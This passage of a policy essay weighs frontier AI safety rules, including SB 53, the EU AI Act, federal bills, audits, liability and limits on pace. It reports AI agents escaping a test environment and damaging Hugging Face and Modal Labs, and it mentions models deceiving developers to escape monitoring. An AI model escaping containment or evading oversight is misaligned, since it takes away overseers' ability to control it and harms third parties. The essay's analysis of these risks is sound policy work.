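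For most open models the conditions favour release, because the models can't do enough damage to justify restricting them. The conditions weigh against releasing a model that could guide an amateur through making a contagious virus, because the developer couldn't pay for a pandemic or recall the weights, and there would be millions of possible users to police instead of one company. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, so a useful test has to measure what the model can do without them.

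The case for a restriction depends on how much danger the release adds. If people can already download an equally capable model, blocking another one prevents nothing, so *e* is zero and the rule fails however terrible the virus would be. If a Chinese company is likely to publish an equivalent in six months, an American restriction delays the danger by six months at most. That delay could be well worth having if governments use it to stockpile vaccines and improve screening of orders for synthetic DNA. If they don't, the restriction delays the benefits of an open model and leaves people just as exposed when the equivalent appears.

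## Which safety rules a supporter of innovation can accept

Laws and bills vary widely in how well they meet these conditions. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and the European Union imposes its own duties. Congress is considering bills that go much further, but had passed none of them by 4 December 2026.

### Disclosure and incident reporting

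California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, makes developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

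One hypothetical firm trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and earns $10 billion a year. A second is a 20-person start-up that earns $5 million a year, spends $8 million and adapts another company's model to handle dentists' paperwork.

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes | No |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Yes, including risk assessments | No |
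| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use of its models | Yes, normally every three months | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes, within 15 days | No |
| Give staff an anonymous way to report dangers | Yes | No |

The law does not cover the start-up, even if the model it adapts is enormous, because only the computing power a company uses itself counts. A training run big enough to be covered would cost about ten times the start-up's annual budget. If investors paid for one, the start-up would become a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to report incidents but, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, would need to publish only a high-level report on its model.

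According to the same analysis, SB 53 sets no standards for what companies disclose. A large developer must explain whether and how it manages risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and then do what it promised, but in principle it could promise very little.

SB 53 lets companies choose their own precautions, but they must show their evidence, and the state can check it. Supporters think this freedom helps the state learn, so that lawmakers can aim later rules at dangers that have turned out to be real. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, presents the law as a way to ease the dilemma of regulating too early or too late.

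Disclosure may warn other people about a dangerous model in time, but it can't stop a company from releasing one. It costs a large developer little, and Dean Ball supports it. Adam Thierer is open to a federal disclosure rule, but he wants Congress to stop states from regulating frontier models, so SB 53 itself is hard for him to accept. The White House opposed a similar bill in Utah.

New York's RAISE Act, which Tam says takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The EU's AI Act requires more of developers whose models were trained with more than 10^25 operations. They must test for serious risks and reduce them, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act has no revenue threshold, so a new company that trained such a model before it had any customers would have to meet all of these requirements.

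The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline for reporting it. In California, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if somebody is hurt. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, unless the model does so in a test designed to provoke this. The Hugging Face incident injured nobody, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI would have had to report it.

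The AI Kill Switch Act, which two congressmen introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, has a similar gap. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful systems. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began in a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

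Europe has had trouble with definitions too. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software repository, perhaps partly because the scope of the reporting duty is unclear. A supporter of innovation has little reason to object to a broader definition of what must be reported. American pilots have reported near misses to a confidential programme since 1976, and this has not stopped planes from flying.

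### Why SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. A year later he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations, with full duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Precautions | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Whatever the developer's published framework promises |
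| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |

Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that the bill might make the public feel safer than they were. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether people would use a model in risky settings.

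These objections can't fully explain his change of mind, because SB 53 also covers only the largest models and ignores how people use them. The obvious difference is that SB 53 demands much less, since it requires a developer to describe its decision about a risk. SB 1047 would have required the developer to decide whether the risk was "unreasonable" and possibly to defend that decision in court later, although there was no agreed way to measure the risk.

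Newsom had also asked a group of experts for advice after the veto. The group's leaders included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047 because she thought it would harm open models and university research. Its report recommended the "trust but verify" approach that SB 53 follows.

Ball changed sides between the two bills as reasoning models improved. In his interview with Wiblin, he also favoured measures that would be useful whichever risk turned out to matter, since the same technical fixes often address both bioweapons and everyday harms. A published safety plan is one such measure, and it requires much less knowledge of the risks than a ban on unreasonable risk does.

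Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives a similar reason for having put transparency first. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the real danger. By June 2026 he thought the evidence from Mythos justified binding rules. Anyone who backed SB 53 because it would produce evidence should be willing to support binding rules if that evidence shows serious enough danger. Otherwise they could oppose any rule indefinitely by saying that we need to learn more first.

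### Private auditors

In an April 2025 paper on private governance, Ball set out an alternative to a regulatory agency. The government would authorise private bodies to write safety standards and check whether developers meet them, and it could withdraw a careless body's authorisation. Joining would be voluntary, but developers that joined and complied would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

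This appeals to someone who distrusts officials, because several bodies could try different standards and none of them could censor a chatbot on a president's behalf. The weak point is the legal protection. A company worth $800 billion that would otherwise lose everything after a $5 trillion attack might lose nothing, so the auditors would have to replace all of the incentive that liability gave it to prevent one. Trading liability for audits is even worse in the case of a $10 billion accident, because the company could have paid its victims in full.

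The FRONTIER Act would make private audits mandatory for some AI developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a revised outline that Trahan published on 19 November. Under the outline, licensed outside auditors would continuously assess developers that had spent at least $5 billion on AI in the previous 36 months. The auditors would work on site and have access to staff and unreleased models. If a company failed to fix a problem, the Commerce Department could, after a hearing, order it to act.

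At first each developer would choose its own assessor, and an assessor that depends on its client for money has a reason to be lenient. Suppose a harsh report would cost the assessor a contract worth $10 million a year for five years, or $50 million in total, and a lenient report had a 10% chance of being discovered. Losing its licence would have to cost the assessor more than $500 million to deter it from being lenient, and few auditing firms are worth that much. Under the revised outline, Commerce would start assigning assessors once there were enough of them, which removes most of the problem.

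Even an honest auditor needs someone to act on its findings. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." She cites the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation.

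There may also be too few customers to justify creating a private market for audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessment might be faster and more independent. A supporter of markets might still prefer private auditors as protection against political interference, but auditors with so few customers would hardly be a competitive industry.

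The idea has unusually broad support. OpenAI, which Ball has since joined, backs the FRONTIER Act. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte defends the original version as a way to protect Americans from catastrophe while giving developers "clear rules of the road". The main burden on innovation is the time engineers must spend answering assessors' questions, and products can be released in the meantime.

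### Liability and insurance

Free-market writers accept liability more readily than any other measure. It applies to firms of every size, and nobody has to ask permission first. Vitalik Buterin would start with it, and Thierer is open to tailored rules. Its main drawback is that suppliers may stop serving customers whose products might lead to lawsuits, as rich suppliers did with the implant makers.

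The draft SAFE AI Act, by two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. Under this rule, Hugging Face and Modal Labs could have claimed their losses from OpenAI. The rule would probably do less for a hospital if an attacker had used a model against it, since the model would have done what its user intended. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a separate House draft from October aims to make it easier for victims to sue AI developers in general.

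Amodei's November essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes a middle position. Companies would pay for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had obeyed a safety law. This is the opposite of Ball's exchange, and it would expose Anthropic itself to liability. It also keeps the advantage that Shavell found in combining lawsuits with regulation.

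The judgment-proof problem remains for the largest disasters. Ball himself doubts that liability and insurance would handle very unlikely catastrophes efficiently, though he thinks this approach might produce many of the technical tools governments need.

### Power to block a release

Three bills before Congress would let the federal government stop a dangerous model. All of them would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department.

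| | FRONTIER Act (revised outline) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Private organisations | Private organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Release | Allowed unless the government intervenes | Needs approval | Model must meet federal standards, and Commerce can block it |
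| Limits on pace | No | No | Yes |

When an agency is short of staff, a duty to get approval delays releases, while a power to block them lets some models out unexamined. For example, if the agency can examine ten models a year and companies finish 20, the other ten must wait under an approval requirement but can be released without one. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a testing requirement binds companies only as far as the testing agency can keep up.

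A deadline would limit the delay. Before 1962 an American drug company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying, unless the FDA objected or extended its review to a maximum of 180 days. A similar rule for AI might give the regulator 30 days, with one extension if tests found something alarming. Safety would then depend on Congress paying for enough testers, but a start-up with an open model wouldn't have to wait indefinitely for a decision.

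The standard of proof for suspending development also matters. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the original FRONTIER Act would have let Commerce order a suspension only if a company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A 1% chance that a model would enable a $5 trillion attack might not count as imminent, but the expected loss would be $50 billion, far more than the roughly $1.7 billion a developer spends in a month if it spends $20 billion a year.

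Anthropic's proposals have varied on this. Its June framework, released with Amodei's essay, would let a government agency block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk. In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would have required the government to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court, and would not have required evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. By the end of November Amodei again wanted regulators to be able to stop unacceptable models, including during training.

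Kevin Frazier, who wants Congress to require vetting of new models, could accept some version of this power. Thierer would give the federal testing centre more authority but rejects any rule that treats new systems as unlawful until officials approve them. That objection counts against the MONITOR Act more than the others. Cochrane's fear of censorship and Crawford's objection to official review also apply to the MONITOR Act. Maloy, a Republican from Utah, sees no conflict between the SAFE AI Act and clear rules for business. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says companies should show that "they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use.

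None of this is close to becoming law. Unpassed bills expire when a new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the incoming Democratic majorities as 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Democrats would still need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and many more Republicans in both houses to override a veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act would also start 18 months after it passed, which is three generations of models if a model stays near the frontier for six months.

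### Limits on pace

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the five principles in Amodei's November essay. The principles would apply only to frontier companies.

1. Companies assess risks when they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and regulators can block the ones that fail.
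3. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's.
4. For 60 to 90 days, a much more capable new model may not help build the next frontier model, except in safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. An agency sets capability thresholds, and companies may not pass them until their safety measures have improved to match.

The last two principles limit the pace of AI development. Amodei wants the waiting period to keep AI from building its own successors faster than people can study them. He prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, presumably because efficiency gains would make a cap less effective. He proposes no figures for the thresholds.

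A company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If "much more capable" meant 20% better on some test, five successive improvements of 15% would double a model's score without triggering the rule. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

Anthropic already keeps its new frontier models out of research on later ones for 14 days, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called this delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone can fall behind its rivals. A law that makes everyone wait removes that risk, at least among American companies. This is the best pro-market argument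 for a legal limit over a voluntary one.

Free-market writers support limits on pace less than any other measure short of a ban. The main drawback is that a few full-length waits could use up the American lead over China. Such limits also require trust in the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who could stop it. Ball opposes pauses too, and Buterin would use his worldwide brake on computing only if liability had proved too weak.

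Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the federal testing centre, limit how fast a company's AI capabilities may grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Others think even that is too little. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's essay by again calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

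### What the White House Accord does

The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September accepted some of the same measures voluntarily. Frontier developers have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters reports a second deadline, 31 January 2027, for minimum standards on internal controls, and names the six companies involved as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

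The Accord's auditors should be at work about a year before the first audits under Illinois law, and long before any part of the SAFE AI Act could take effect. The Accord also lets companies stop if an audit proves useless, so a supporter of permissionless innovation can easily accept it.

But a company has no legal duty to fix the problems an audit finds, and it can leave the Accord without breaking any law. Amodei argues in his November essay that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger everyone. The Accord could still make a later law cheaper to comply with, because by the time Congress votes, auditors may have learned which checks find real faults, and the companies will already have paid to set them up.

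### One national rule or many

Pre-emption means that a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Technology companies want it because they would rather follow one set of rules than 50. The strongest version is a ceiling, which stops states from setting stricter rules. A floor overrides only weaker state laws.

The industry's case for federal pre-emption of state AI laws is partly fiscal. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by a trade group's economist that pre-emption would improve the government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, based on the group's own assumptions. According to the same analysis, there were 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

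Only a few of those laws concern catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Most of any saving would have to come from overriding the others, which cover subjects such as deepfakes and hiring software. Overriding a frontier AI law such as SB 53 would do little to help a shop that wants to use a chatbot.

The sums are much smaller for frontier laws alone. If ten states each required a separate $10 million audit, a single national audit would save each developer $90 million a year, or $450 million for five developers. A weaker national rule would cancel the whole saving if it raised the annual chance of a $5 trillion disaster by 0.009 percentage points, or about 1 in 11,000.

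So the strength of the federal law matters far more than the number of forms. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have blocked state AI regulation without a federal rule to replace it. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei wrote it would bring "the worst of both worlds", because states could not act and there would be no national policy. After the Senate rejected the moratorium, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

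In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered real federal rules in exchange for three years of pre-emption of state laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would have brought the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. It would also have overridden a Californian law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good.

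The FRONTIER Act narrowed the override of state law to three subjects: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November revision then allowed states to set stricter rules on those subjects. Neither of the other two bills overrides stronger state laws. Anthropic had said in June that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework. Its leaked bill would have overridden some state laws anyway, but the company then promised to rewrite that wording. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

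A federal floor protects safety but may save companies little, since states can keep adding duties. It also leaves room for lawsuits. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". For example, a state might require incident reports within 72 hours but no audits, while the federal law might require audits but allow 15 days for reports. Which law counts as more protective would depend on whether a court compares them clause by clause or as a whole.

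A better compromise would make the paperwork uniform across states and let each state set its own safety requirements. SB 53 already does this in a small way, because California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. If states also had to accept the same audit report, developers would avoid most of the duplication, and a state could still demand an extra test. California doesn't object to pre-emption in principle, since SB 53 overrides city and county rules on catastrophic risk (Plural Policy, 2025).

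### Design features that protect innovation

All these measures use thresholds to spare small firms, but the thresholds differ. Suppose a developer spends $1.5 billion a year on AI. It trained its main model with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $150 million, and it earns $600 million a year from that model.

| Measure | Threshold | Is this developer covered? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, full duties | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Yes |
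| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million in training costs and $500 million in revenue from the system | Yes |
| Anthropic's June framework | 10^25 operations, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research | Yes |
| FRONTIER outline, continuous assessment | $5 billion in AI spending over 36 months | No, it has spent $4.5 billion |

The details of Anthropic's framework come from The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A higher threshold exempts more firms, but it also misses any company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, which DeepSeek's success suggests is possible. Ball thinks thresholds based on computing power will become outdated and would rather regulate companies than models. The FRONTIER outline moves in that direction by counting a company's total spending, including that of its affiliates. This prevents a developer from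 escaping the rules by splitting itself up, but a sufficiently efficient developer could still stay below the threshold.

Anthropic proposes reviewing the thresholds at least once a year and eventually basing them on tests of what a model can do instead of on computing power. That is the right aim in principle, but somebody would then have to test a model to know whether the law covers it, so a rough computing threshold will probably remain useful for deciding which models to test.

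Expiry dates are another way to limit harm, but they favour whichever side benefits when Congress does nothing. If Congress is deadlocked, a safety rule with a five-year limit lapses, while a pre-emption that expires, as it would have after three years under the Great American AI Act, returns power to the states. A bill could easily include both kinds of expiry date. A supporter of innovation who worries that rules only accumulate might ask for one on safety rules, and a safety advocate who worries about weak federal law should ask for one on the pre-emption.

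Some people would rather set goals and let companies decide how to meet them. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent AI verification, supports the FRONTIER Act for this reason. In a statement on Capitol Releases, he calls for competing verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Accountability for outcomes suits frequent harms such as fraud, where a careless verifier would soon have a visible record of failures, but not rare catastrophes. A verifier that approved every model without checking it would probably have no failures on its record for years.

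The government could deal with this by testing the verifiers. It might, for example, give them models with hidden faults and take away the licence of any firm that repeatedly missed them. Developers could still choose their own methods, and nobody would have to wait for a disaster to find out which verifiers were reliable.

### Whether acceptable rules are strong enough

Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but fears they will be too weak. The major laboratories already test their models, so a law requiring tests may change nothing. He also points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy. A reluctant company could treat a risk report as a writing exercise, and he doesn't know how a law could prevent this.

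This objection is strongest against disclosure rules. OpenAI released Astra after outside testers had said they couldn't determine whether it was safe. A law that only required OpenAI to publish that finding would have embarrassed the company but would still have allowed the release.

Stricter rules aren't necessarily better targeted, though. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement is much stricter than SB 53, but it applies to release, and the Hugging Face agents did their damage before any release. Liability would have made OpenAI pay for the economic damage, but there was little of it. A waiting period before a new model is allowed to help build its successor would not have kept the agents in their test environment either.

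The measures most likely to have helped are inspecting that test environment and requiring developers to assess a model before using it internally. Amodei's outline, the revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act all give outsiders a way to carry out at least one of these checks. Neither needs to delay a product that is ready to sell, because both happen during development. A supporter of innovation may therefore find them easier to accept than a licence, and they may also do more about this danger.

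These rules do require companies to let outsiders see valuable secrets. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators access similar to an employee's but have not given them full access, because they want to protect their intellectual property. That is an ordinary commercial motive, which even companies with nothing else to hide would have. A law could protect these secrets with strict confidentiality rules and penalties for leaks, as bank supervision does, but a voluntary promise lets each company decide how much an evaluator may see.
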